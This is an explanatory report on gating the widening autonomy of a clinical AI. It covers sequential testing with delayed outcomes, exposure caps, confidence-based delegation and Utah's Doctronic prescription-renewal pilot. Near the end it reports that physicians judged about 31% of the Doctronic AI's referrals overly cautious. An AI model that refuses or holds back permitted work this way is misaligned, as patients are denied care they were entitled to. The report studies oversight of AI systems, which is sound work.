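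A confidence sequence is the matching form of confidence interval. It contains every rate of harm that the e-values have not ruled out, and with 95% confidence it contains the true rate at every moment of the test. For *n* results with standard deviation σ, a common approximate version extends this far on each side of the average:

(σ/*n*) × √[(*n* + *r*) ln((*n* + *r*)/(*r*α²))]

The clinic would choose *r* in advance to make the sequence narrowest around the planned sample size. Even at that size, the sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, so matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as many cases. That is a lot of extra cases for a clinic whose committee meets every few months, and planned checks would serve it better. Anytime-valid methods make more sense where software updates the results daily and many people can see them.

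### What the delay does to early stopping

Pipeline cases are decided cases whose outcomes are not yet known. With steady intake, their number equals the intake rate times the delay. At 2,000 discharges a month and a delay of 12 months, the clinic will have 24,000 pipeline cases by the time its first outcome is known.

Suppose the AI decides every case and its true rate is 1.5%. Wald's test needs about 1,950 outcomes on average to fail the AI, or roughly one month's discharges. Those outcomes are complete after 13 months. By then the AI will have discharged 26,000 patients and caused about 130 more late diagnoses than the specialists would have. Only about ten of those extra diagnoses will be among the patients used in the test.

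Enrolment in the randomised test takes about eight months, so stopping early on complete outcomes would spare none of its patients unless enrolment were slower.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much of the expected saving in participants is lost as the delay grows, for two-group trials with two to five analyses. Once the delay exceeded a quarter of the recruitment period, at least half the saving was gone. In the worst case, with five analyses, the loss reached 215%. A loss above 100% means the sequential trial enrols more people than a trial with a single analysis, because the sequential trial always reaches its maximum size, which is larger than the single-analysis trial's.

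One real example is a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 people in seven months and measure the outcome after 24 weeks. The public registration did not give the number of analyses, so the calculation assumes three, with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. By the time the first 74 outcomes were known, the other 146 people would already have joined. The interim analyses therefore could not have reduced the number of people recruited, and a trial with only one analysis would have needed 214.

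At the clinic, the delay is about 1.4 times the recruitment period. To reduce it to a quarter of the recruitment period, the clinic would have to spread intake over four years, at about 350 patients a month, and might wait five years for an answer. A cap on pipeline cases can enforce a compromise. Delaying the first check also helps a little. In three-stage designs, Mukherjee and colleagues found a maximum loss of 125% with checks at 60% and 90% of the sample, compared with 187% with checks at 25% and 50%.

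Early stopping saves time even when outcomes arrive late. Hampson and Jennison describe a stroke trial with a 120-day delay, including data cleaning, in which a fixed design takes 484 days and a sequential design optimised for speed averages 360. That saves 124 days, almost the same as the 123 it would save with immediate outcomes. A sequential test therefore mainly helps the clinic get an answer sooner, and the clinic needs other ways to protect patients in the meantime.

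### Stopping intake before deciding

Hampson and Jennison designed a test that plans for pipeline cases from the start by separating the decision to stop intake from the decision to pass or fail. At each interim check *k*, the committee calculates a test statistic *S*<sub>*k*</sub> from the outcomes it has, with higher values favouring the new option:

- If *S*<sub>*k*</sub> lies between a lower limit *l*<sub>*k*</sub> and an upper limit *u*<sub>*k*</sub>, intake continues.
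- If it reaches either limit, intake stops for good, and the committee waits for every pipeline outcome.
- The committee then recalculates the statistic with all the data and passes the new option if the result is at least *c*<sub>*k*</sub>.

The final threshold *c*<sub>*k*</sub> can be lower than *u*<sub>*k*</sub>, so a promising result may weaken slightly and still pass. The error-spending version sets *c*<sub>*k*</sub> so that, if the new option is no better than the null hypothesis allows, a strong interim result followed by a final failure is as likely as a weak interim result followed by a final pass. This keeps the overall risk of a false pass at the planned level.

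One example tests a cholesterol treatment whose effect appears after four weeks. A single analysis needs 86 patients. If the true effect is moderate, a sequential test needs about 70 on average when outcomes are immediate and 78 with the delay. Longer delays shrink the saving further. In an example where the delay is half the recruitment period, the saving is only 6.5%.

An early signal can recover some of the loss. In the same example, a trial of a treatment to prevent fractures over five years, investigators also measure bone density after one year. If bone density and fractures have a correlation of magnitude 0.9, the average saving rises from 6.5% to 14.1%. The early measurement improves only the interim estimates, and the final decision depends only on fractures, so bone density need not be a valid surrogate. The clinic would gain much less, because the earlier figures show a correlation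 of only about 0.2 between re-referrals and late diagnosis. That would add less than 5% to the information at an interim check.

The special design may not be worth the trouble. Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*, compared it with an ordinary group sequential test. In one typical setting, the chance of detecting a real effect was 88.9% with the special design and 87.8% with the ordinary one. They concluded that the choice could be based on practical convenience. Chick, Forster and Pertile also count the benefits to participants and the cost of switching technologies, and show that the length of the delay determines the best design.

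In the original design, an AI can pass even after an interim result bad enough to stop intake, which the clinic should avoid. Schüürhuis and colleagues also tested a variant that requires good results both before and after the pipeline outcomes arrive. Its overall power was similar (88.2%), and it would be easier to defend to patients.

### Harms that arrive before safe outcomes

The clinic learns of a late diagnosis as soon as another doctor makes it, but it needs the full 12 months to know that a discharge was safe. If it feeds outcomes into a test in the order they arrive, the first ones will all be harms. Wald's test fails an AI if the first six outcomes are all late diagnoses. With the timing of diagnoses used in the previous section, an AI as good as the specialists would reach six and fail the test in little more than two months.

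The opposite mistake is to count every discharge as harmless until a diagnosis appears. The AI would then pass after 708 discharges without a diagnosis, which takes 11 days, so almost any AI could pass.

The same errors distort an ordinary estimate. Suppose 1% of the patients an AI discharges will have a late diagnosis within a year. The AI has discharged five batches of 6,000 patients each, 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3 months ago. There have been 120 late diagnoses in the two batches that have completed their year of follow-up, and 120 so far in the other three.

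| Method | Calculation | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| All known outcomes | 240 / 12,120 | 2.0% |
| All discharges | 240 / 30,000 | 0.8% |
| Completed batches only | 120 / 12,000 | 1.0% |

Dividing by all discharges would make even an AI with a true rate of 1.6% appear to have a rate of 1.28%, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.4%, so the AI would pass.

A cohort analysis avoids both errors because it selects patients by the date the AI discharged them, regardless of what the clinic knows about them. The full 12 months must have passed since each patient's discharge, and the clinic leaves diagnoses in more recent patients for a later analysis. The clinic should also fix a cutoff date and allow time for records to arrive. Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials with interim analyses*, describe a trial that extracts its data six weeks after the cutoff and excludes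 any event that happened during those six weeks.

Tsiatis and Davidian show how to use the incomplete batches without bias. One of their examples is a Covid-19 trial in which investigators learn of a death at once but can classify survivors only after 90 days. Their basic method weights each known outcome by 1/*K*(*u*), where *u* is the time it took to become known and *K*(*u*) is the share of patients who joined at least that long ago.

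At the clinic, all five batches have been followed for three months, so a diagnosis in that period counts once. Only four have been followed for six months, so a diagnosis between three and six months counts 5/4 times. The later weights are 5/3 and 5/2. With 120, 72, 36 and 12 diagnoses in the four periods, the weighted total is:

120 + 72 × 5/4 + 36 × 5/3 + 12 × 5/2 = 300

Dividing by 30,000 patients gives 1.0%, the same estimate as a survival curve. The margin of error is about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the completed batches alone. The clinic would get the same margin from complete outcomes for nearly 22,000 patients, instead of the 12,000 in the completed batches.

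In simulations of the Covid-19 trial with an effective drug, this weighting reduced average enrolment from 593 to 565. Adding information about patients' characteristics and progress reduced it to 532, and the trial stopped after an average of 232 days instead of 284. The risk of a false finding stayed near 2.5%. The basic method assumes that patients who join later resemble those who joined earlier, and it still needs some patients with complete follow-up. Even with this method, the clinic could not pass an AI in the first year.

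### When late results overturn a pass

Outcomes still pending when a test passes the AI may turn out worse than those already observed. In an example from Hampson and Jennison, a trial stops because its statistic of 2.4 exceeds the boundary of 2.3, but late results lower the statistic to 2.1. Unless the investigators agreed beforehand on how to handle this case, they can argue for either verdict.

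Reversals are uncommon overall, with a chance of at most 1% in the cholesterol example, but they are more likely when a pass only just crosses the boundary. In a two-stage design where the delay is 30% of the recruitment period, a treatment with no real effect that lands exactly on the upper boundary has a 54% chance of losing its pass when the late outcomes arrive. The chance is only 4% for a treatment with the planned effect, so late results are a useful check on passes that were due to luck.

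If late data arrive unexpectedly, Hall and Ding (2008), in *Sequential tests and estimates after overrunning based on p-value combination*, propose weighting the two parts by the amount of information in each:

*z* = (√*n*<sub>1</sub> × *z*<sub>1</sub> + √*n*<sub>2</sub> × *z*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *z*<sub>1</sub> is the result that stopped the test, adjusted for the repeated checks; *z*<sub>2</sub> is the result from the late data alone; and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of cases. In a trial of implanted defibrillators, the late data were about a tenth as large as the main data and agreed with them. The *p*-value fell from 0.0084 to 0.0009.

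At the clinic, the late data could include many more cases than the test. Suppose the AI passes the test on 4,000 complete cases with *z*<sub>1</sub> = 2.5, and the 24,000 pipeline cases then show a rate at the limit, so that *z*<sub>2</sub> = 0. The combined value is 2.5 × √(4,000/28,000) = 0.94, far below the 1.96 needed to pass. Hall and Ding mention giving late data less weight to make reversals rarer, but the clinic would then be giving less weight to most of its evidence.

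Asikanius and colleagues argue that once a trial has met its threshold, a later analysis cannot undo the hypothesis test. Further data improve the estimate, which they say can still change the judgement of whether benefits outweigh risks. The clinic can accept both points if it separates the test result from the AI's permission to act. The committee should state before the test that a pass is provisional until the pipeline outcomes are complete, and that autonomy will not widen before then. If the updated confidence interval then includes 1.5%, specialists should go back to approving each discharge while the clinic collects more evidence, even though such an interval does not prove that the AI is unsafe.

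### Different thresholds for harm and success

As with early signals, stopping a test because the AI looks harmful should require less evidence than passing the AI, since the committee can restart a test it stopped by mistake. Wald's test already works this way, because the AI fails once the results are about ten times as probable at a rate of 1.5% as at 1%, but passes only once they are 36 times as probable at 1% as at 1.5%.

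Evidence of harm can also arrive sooner. If the AI matches the specialists, the clinic would expect about eight late diagnoses within three months among the first 2,000 patients, and it could pause the AI if there were 14 or more. An AI with a true rate of 1% would trigger the pause about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% about 73% of the time. The clinic would have this result after four months, nine months before the same patients' outcomes are complete. If it repeats the check every month, false alarms will accumulate, so the pauses need an error budget too. Few late diagnoses in the first three months should not count towards a pass, because slow-growing cancers surface later.

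Asikanius and colleagues prefer "non-binding" rules for stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed, because the decision to stop also depends on other information, such as safety data. Under a non-binding rule, the committee may continue after a bad result without raising the risk of a false pass. This works only if the pass threshold is calculated as if the rule stopped no bad systems. Wald's threshold of 36 is slightly lower than the e-value's 40 because it assumes the rule will stop some bad systems that would otherwise have passed. A committee that wants to be free to continue should therefore use 40.

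A success boundary also needs a minimum amount of follow-up, however good the early results are. Asikanius and colleagues recommend scheduling interim checks only when there will be enough safety data to support the final decision. For the clinic, this means having enough complete cases both in total and from each patient group named in its standard.

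## Designing the stages of wider autonomy

Back-testing and parallel running can show that an AI is ready to act on real cases, but they can't show what will happen once it does. The clinic can find that out only by letting some of the AI's discharges take effect. It should do so in stages, each small enough that the harm would be tolerable if the AI turned out worse than the earlier tests suggested. Before the clinic widens the AI's autonomy from one stage to the next, the AI must meet a condition written in advance, called a gate.

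### From advice to sampled review

| Stage | What happens at the clinic | New evidence | Protection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A specialist decides with the AI's recommendation on screen | Whether specialists decide better with the advice | The specialist's judgement is no longer independent of the AI |
| Approval before effect | The AI prepares the discharge, and a specialist approves or rejects it | How often specialists reject a discharge, and why | The specialist no longer has to reach a decision unaided |
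| Review after effect | The AI discharges the patient, and a specialist reads the case within a week | How patients and family doctors respond to the AI's own discharges | Nobody can stop a wrong discharge before it reaches the patient |
| Sampled review | The AI discharges the patient, and specialists read a random 10% of cases | What happens to patients whom no specialist has checked | Nine patients in ten lose their second reader |

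On Liu and Liu's proposed scale, advice is A1, approval before effect is A2, and later review, whether full or sampled, is A3. Moving from full to sampled review therefore leaves the level unchanged, although it removes much of the protection. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law that divides clinical AI similarly, into systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act before review under an approved protocol, and systems that act without meaningful review.

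If specialists approve 99% of the AI's proposed discharges during the approval stage, the AI may be very good, or the specialists may have stopped reading the referrals. The clinic can test this by mixing in old referrals of patients who later received a serious diagnosis, presented as if the AI had recommended discharge. If specialists reject only 3 of 20 such cases, their approval was giving patients little protection.

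Review after effect can also make the AI look safer than it is, because the outcomes reflect the work of both the AI and the reviewers. Suppose the AI's rate of late diagnosis would be 2% without reviewers, made up of 1% that the specialists would also have missed and 1% that they would have caught. If reviewers recall 80% of the patients in the second group in time, the recorded rate will be 1.2%, which is within the clinic's limit of 1.5%. Before moving to sampled review, the clinic should therefore count every recalled patient who turns out to have a serious disease as a late diagnosis.

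### Choosing which cases to hand over first

Jia and colleagues propose that the AI decide a subset of cases alone. The clinic can also widen autonomy by adding types of cases to that subset. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association asks which tasks an AI agent may perform and in which situations.

In choosing which cases the AI should decide first, whether the clinic could recover from a mistake matters more than how easy the cases are. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) treats competence as necessary but not sufficient for wider authority, which also depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and limit its consequences. Liu and Liu developed these criteria for machines that physically handle patients, but the criteria also suit discharge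 decisions. A patient wrongly discharged with a mild rash will probably come back, and the delay will do little harm, but a patient with a fast-growing cancer may have no symptoms until treatment can no longer help. Mild rashes are therefore a better place to start, even if the AI finds the cancer referrals easier to judge.

An AI's success on easy cases is weak evidence of how it will do on harder ones. Suppose 1,800 of the clinic's 2,000 monthly discharges fall in a lower risk band, where specialists have a late-diagnosis rate of 0.5%, and 200 fall in an upper band, where their rate is 5.5%. The specialists would then have 9 + 11 = 20 late diagnoses a month. An AI that matched them in the lower band but doubled their rate in the upper band would have 9 + 22 = 31, or 1.55% of discharges, which is over the limit, and even years of flawless results in the lower band would not reveal the problem.

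Evidence carries over better from riskier cases to safer ones than the reverse, as in Pluto and Tasche's method for loans, so the clinic needs a separate gate for the upper band. While the AI acts alone in the lower band, it can prepare upper-band discharges for approval, which builds evidence about those patients at little risk to them.

Increasing the volume of a familiar kind of case increases the number of people a hidden fault could harm, even though it seems safer because it introduces no new kind of decision. The outcome delay makes that number large, because the system keeps deciding cases before outcomes can reveal the fault.

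### The exposure cap

An exposure cap limits how many AI-decided cases may be awaiting their outcomes at one time. Suppose the AI discharges *λ* patients a month, outcomes take *D* months to appear, and the AI's rate of harm could plausibly exceed the specialists' by at most *e*. With steady intake, the AI has *λ* × *D* open (pipeline) cases, so the possible extra harm among them is up to *λ* × *D* × *e*.

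If the clinic will tolerate at most *H* extra harms among the open cases, the largest intake it can allow is:

*λ* = *H* / (*D* × *e*)

Suppose the committee would tolerate 10 extra late diagnoses and thinks the AI's rate could be as high as 2%, which is 1 percentage point above the specialists' rate. It can then allow 10/0.01 = 1,000 open cases, or about 83 discharges a month. Handing over all 2,000 discharges a month could result in 240 extra late diagnoses.

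The cap slows the collection of evidence. Wald's test needs about 3,100 outcomes on average to pass an AI that matches the specialists. At 83 patients a month, the AI would take 37 months to discharge that many patients, and the last outcomes would arrive 12 months later, so the test would take about four years.

The cap does not limit the total harm, either. If the AI's true rate is 2%, Wald's test will need roughly 750 outcomes, or about 21 months, to fail the AI. By then the AI will have discharged 1,750 patients and caused about 17 extra late diagnoses, 10 of them among the open cases.

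Reviewing every discharge after it takes effect can ease the conflict considerably, because it protects some of the patients whom only the AI would have missed and so reduces the excess harm.

| Share of extra harmful discharges that reviewers catch in time | Excess that still reaches patients | Open cases allowed | Discharges a month | Time to 3,100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 1,000 | 83 | 49 months |
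| Half | 0.5 points | 2,000 | 167 | 31 months |
| 80% | 0.2 points | 5,000 | 417 | 19 months |

The clinic should measure the reviewers' share instead of assuming it, for example with the old referrals described above.

Evidence from parallel running can also justify a lower *e*, but if the committee assumes that the AI's own excess is below 0.5 percentage points, it is assuming what the test is supposed to show. Early signals help less than the formula suggests. If the clinic could detect a bad AI within four months, the formula would allow 250 discharges a month. But the three-month check in the previous section used 2,000 patients. The AI would take eight months to discharge that many at that rate, so the result would arrive after 11 months. Sharing the test among ten clinics would produce evidence ten times as fast, but it would also put ten times as many patients at risk.

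The committee can also accept more than 10 extra harms, which may be reasonable because a strict cap keeps a good AI from most patients.

### Delegating only the cases the AI is confident about

Within a stage, the clinic can let the AI act alone on some cases and send the rest to specialists. The simplest rule uses a confidence threshold, so that the AI acts only if its confidence *s* is at least *τ*. Two quantities describe the result:

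- Coverage, *c*, is the share of cases at or above the threshold.
- Selective risk, *r*, is the share of those cases that the AI gets wrong.

If people get a share *a* of the remaining cases right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

*R* = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It lowers selective risk only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

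In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Scale AI, which builds and evaluates AI systems. They asked 16 systems the same 750 audit questions about past hospital patients, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage.

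The researchers randomly divided the cases in half. On the first 375, they chose for each system the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while keeping estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above the 76% target. They then applied each threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

The 5-point cushion allowed for luck in choosing the threshold. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the cushion, compared with 46% without it.

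| System | Accuracy with no human review | Cases sent to people | Reliability (lower bound) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | Qualified |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | Qualified |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | Not qualified |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | Qualified, but decided nothing alone |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, none of which worked as a threshold.

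The human reviewers in these results are hypothetical, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed they would get 90% of the cases sent to them right. No system exceeded 90% on the cases it kept, so no threshold could raise overall reliability above that level. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people. Some results depend heavily on the assumption about reviewers. GPT-5.6-Luna would not qualify if reviewers were right less than 89% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they were right only 68% of the time. Real reviewers might well fall short of 90%, because the threshold sends them the hardest cases.

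A similar limit applies at the clinic. If the AI decides cases in the lower risk band and the specialists keep those in the upper one, the specialists will still have 11 late diagnoses a month, so even a perfect AI could not bring the overall rate of late diagnosis below 0.55%.

The clinic would also need a much stricter target. The reliability figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 16% of the verdicts it would have issued alone, which might be tolerable in a retrospective audit but not when discharging patients. The clinic should compare the AI with specialists on the same patients, because an AI with a 1% rate in the lower band would be within the overall limit of 1.5% but have twice the specialists' rate for those patients.

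### Randomising within a stage

A threshold sends different kinds of patients to the AI and the specialists, so their results are not directly comparable. To get a fair comparison, the clinic can first determine which patients are eligible for the AI, then randomly assign some of them to the AI and the rest to the specialists during the same months.

The two groups need not be equal in size. The earlier calculation for a randomised test required 8,300 patients in each group. With a control group *m* times as large as the AI's group, the number of AI-decided patients needed is about:

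*n*<sub>A</sub> = 4,160 × (1 + 1/*m*)

If the AI discharges 83 patients a month and the specialists discharge 1,917, *m* is 23 and the AI group needs only about 4,300 patients. This nearly halves the number of people exposed to an unproven system, and the larger control group adds little work because the specialists would have decided those cases anyway. However, intake would still take more than four years. If the AI discharges 417 patients a month, its group needs about 5,300 patients and intake takes 13 months.

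Patients discharged by the AI and patients discharged by specialists must have the same follow-up. If specialists review every discharge by the AI but none by their colleagues, they will find diseases in the AI's patients that might not otherwise have been found within a year, and the AI will look worse than it is. The clinic should therefore have a random share of the specialists' discharges reviewed in the same way, without telling reviewers who made each decision.

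Randomising patients cannot capture every effect. For example, specialists may get worse at judging simple referrals if they rarely see them, which would affect both groups. To measure that, a health service would have to randomise whole clinics.

### How far a clean record can justify the next step

Organisations often start a new system on a small scale and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how large an expansion a record of safe operation can support. Their main example is self-driving vehicles.

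They begin with the probability *P*, judged before operation starts, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. They then apply conservative Bayesian inference. After a period without accidents, the chance of getting through a further period *k* times as long is at least the lowest value, for any *x* between 0 and 1, of:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*<sup>*k*+1</sup>] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

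Here *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first period without an accident. The lowest value comes from a fault rare enough to have caused no accident so far but common enough to cause one soon. The table shows how large *P* must be for 95% confidence that the next period will also be free of accidents.

| Next period, as a multiple of the past one | *P* needed |
|---|---|
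| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

A clean record adds most to confidence when the next step is small compared with the record. If the step is 100 times as large as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from *P*.

Faster growth also uses up the permitted operation sooner. In one example with *P* at 92%, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. That record supports another ten years with the same five vehicles, but only ten months if the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the operator adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the supported period never falls below about 15 months.

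The argument has several conditions:

- Evidence from before operation must justify *P*.
- The system and its use must stay the same, or someone must show that the changes have not reduced safety.
- Future cases must resemble past ones. A summer of safe driving says little about winter.
- No accident may occur, because a single one destroys the confidence gained.

Bishop and colleagues think the method is well suited to simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines. For cars on public roads, they do not expect anyone to be very confident that the system is free of faults. They suggest using a very low accident rate instead of zero, but this works only for a short early period.

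The clinic cannot apply the argument to late diagnoses, because even its specialists have about 20 a month. It could apply the argument to failures that should never happen, such as discharging a patient whose referral mentions a symptom that always requires an appointment. Reviewers can spot these failures within days.

For rare harms that take a year to appear, the delay makes the argument much weaker. Only cases with known outcomes count towards the clean record, while open cases, whose outcomes are still unknown, already use up part of the next step. Suppose *P* supports a next period as long as the past one. After 18 months at steady intake, the clinic has six months' worth of complete cases. These justify another six months' worth, but 12 months' worth are already open. The record will not cover even the open cases until month 24.

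*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous vehicles, argues that relying purely on accident-free testing exposes road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. It proposes basing each expansion on the safety case, the full argument and evidence that the system is safe. The objection to relying on testing is strongest at the start, when there is no record and the public's protection depends entirely on *P*. But assessments made before operation can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. The clinic can use both approaches by requiring a clean record and an explanation of every fault and near miss before each expansion.

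### A model gate

The gate below sets the conditions for moving from review after effect to sampled review. It is based on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of the extra harmful discharges, so the clinic has allowed the AI 417 discharges a month.

| Part of the gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permission sought | The AI discharges up to 800 patients a month, and specialists examine a random 10% |
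| System and patients | The same software version, confidence threshold and types of patient as in the evidence |
| Evidence | A randomised comparison of at least 5,300 patients discharged by the AI and about 20,000 discharged by specialists in the same months |
| Threshold | The 95% interval for the difference in late diagnoses lies wholly below 0.5 percentage points; no named patient group exceeds its own limit; no discharge despite a listed warning symptom |
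| Matured share | 100% of the AI's discharges have 12 months of follow-up, plus six weeks for records to arrive |
| Sign-off | The independent committee and the clinic's medical director, each of whom can refuse; the developer presents evidence but has no vote |
| Expiry | After 18 months, or at once if the software or the referral process changes materially |
| If the AI fails | It stays at an earlier stage, and any new attempt uses new patients |

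To reach a matured share of 100%, the clinic has to stop autonomous discharges once the AI has made 5,300. For the next year, the AI prepares discharges for approval, so it remains useful while the outcomes arrive. If it kept discharging patients autonomously at 417 a month, only about half of its discharges would have known outcomes when the committee met.

The limit of 800 cases a month requires the committee to accept more possible harm than before. If the AI's excess is just under the margin, its 9,600 open cases could include 48 extra late diagnoses, and a 10% sample would prevent few of them. At the full 2,000 a month, there could be 120. To keep the number at 10 at that volume, the clinic would have to show that the AI's excess is below about 0.04 percentage points, and no test of practical size could show that. A pass justifies raising the tolerance of 10, which was meant for an unproven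 system, but the committee should write the new number into the permission it signs.

The expiry date has to allow for the outcome delay. If the permission lasted 12 months, the committee would have to decide whether to renew it with almost no outcomes from the new stage. The permission therefore expires after 18 months, when about 4,800 patients discharged under sampled review will have complete follow-up. If the committee has not renewed it by then, specialists automatically go back to reviewing every discharge, and the AI's intake returns to 417 a month. Without that default, the permission could continue indefinitely without being re-examined.

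## How staged approval has worked in practice

Utah's prescription pilots move through much the same stages as the hypothetical clinic, from requiring approval of each decision before it takes effect to reviewing a sample of decisions. Utah was the first US state to approve AI for renewing prescriptions, according to *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

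The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The company tests its product while the state gathers evidence on whether to change the rule. These agreements do not affect federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that federal law technically does not let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

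### Doctronic's three phases

The first company to take part was Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a video-visit service. Its terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title. The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

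A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers its questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. The software either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
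|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

On Liu and Liu's scale, phase one is A2 and the other two are A3. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. But it doesn't set the results needed to advance. The office decides whether the results are good enough, and it must approve the move from phase one to phase two.

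The Utah Office of AI Policy has since changed the first gate, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement. The original list has only five drugs in its class for preventing blood clots, and wrongly renewing one can cause a serious bleed. If requests had been spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 would have been for those drugs, and under the old rule the whole class would have advanced on that evidence.

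The office also removed two drugs from the list. One was flecainide, which raised the death rate among heart-attack survivors in the CAST trial.

Published accounts of the phases differ. Hooper Lundy reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which matches the later rule but not the text signed in October. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000. If one renewal in 100 had a certain fault, the 100 cases in a 10% sample would include no example of it 37% of the time, while the full 1,000 would almost certainly include several.

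### The first results

Doctronic's main evidence before the prescription-renewal pilot was a company study, cited in its proposal, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends more on what has changed since the last prescription.

In May 2026 the office published results from the first five months of phase one, which Fierce Healthcare summarises:

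- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician.
- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time.
- In 97% of recommended renewals, either the first physician or a second one agreed.

In the remaining 9% of renewals, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Physicians considered 69% of the AI's referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. Across all requests, the first physician therefore agreed with the AI about 85% of the time (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%).

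The 97% figure favours the system because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could only turn disagreements into agreements, and it did so for about two-thirds of the questioned renewals. For example, suppose that two physicians would each accept 70% of an AI's renewals, independently of each other. Under this rule the AI would score 91%, because only 9% of the renewals would satisfy neither physician.

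The second review is still useful because it shows that some of the first physicians' objections reflected individual habits. A fairer figure would require a second physician to also review a random share of the renewals the first accepted. Without that, 91% is the better number to quote. It is also uncertain, because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. Even with 250 reviewed renewals, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 94%. The state has started an independent review.

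Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it had been too cautious. If it approved all of them, the share of requests renewed would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the tuned version might also approve some requests that physicians would have stopped. After this change, the phase one results would no longer describe the system in use. The office has said that it welcomes caution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

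An earlier status report, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its cases of disagreement as minor or, at most, moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most of the relevant measures were due in later phases.

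Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, so these results all come from a period when a physician approved every renewal. They cannot show what happens when the AI acts before a physician does. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision under the office's rules.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that each renewal calls for a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

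The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that patients must see a clinician regularly, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. It invited the board to help review the pilot's data, especially agreement and referral rates. According to Fierce Healthcare, the two bodies have since formed a joint working group.

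The state's answer was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it is weaker against the board's worry about outdated treatment, which is about the long period after physicians stop approving each renewal. Agreement rates would not resolve that worry, because each renewal can look reasonable while the patient slowly stops benefiting from the drug.

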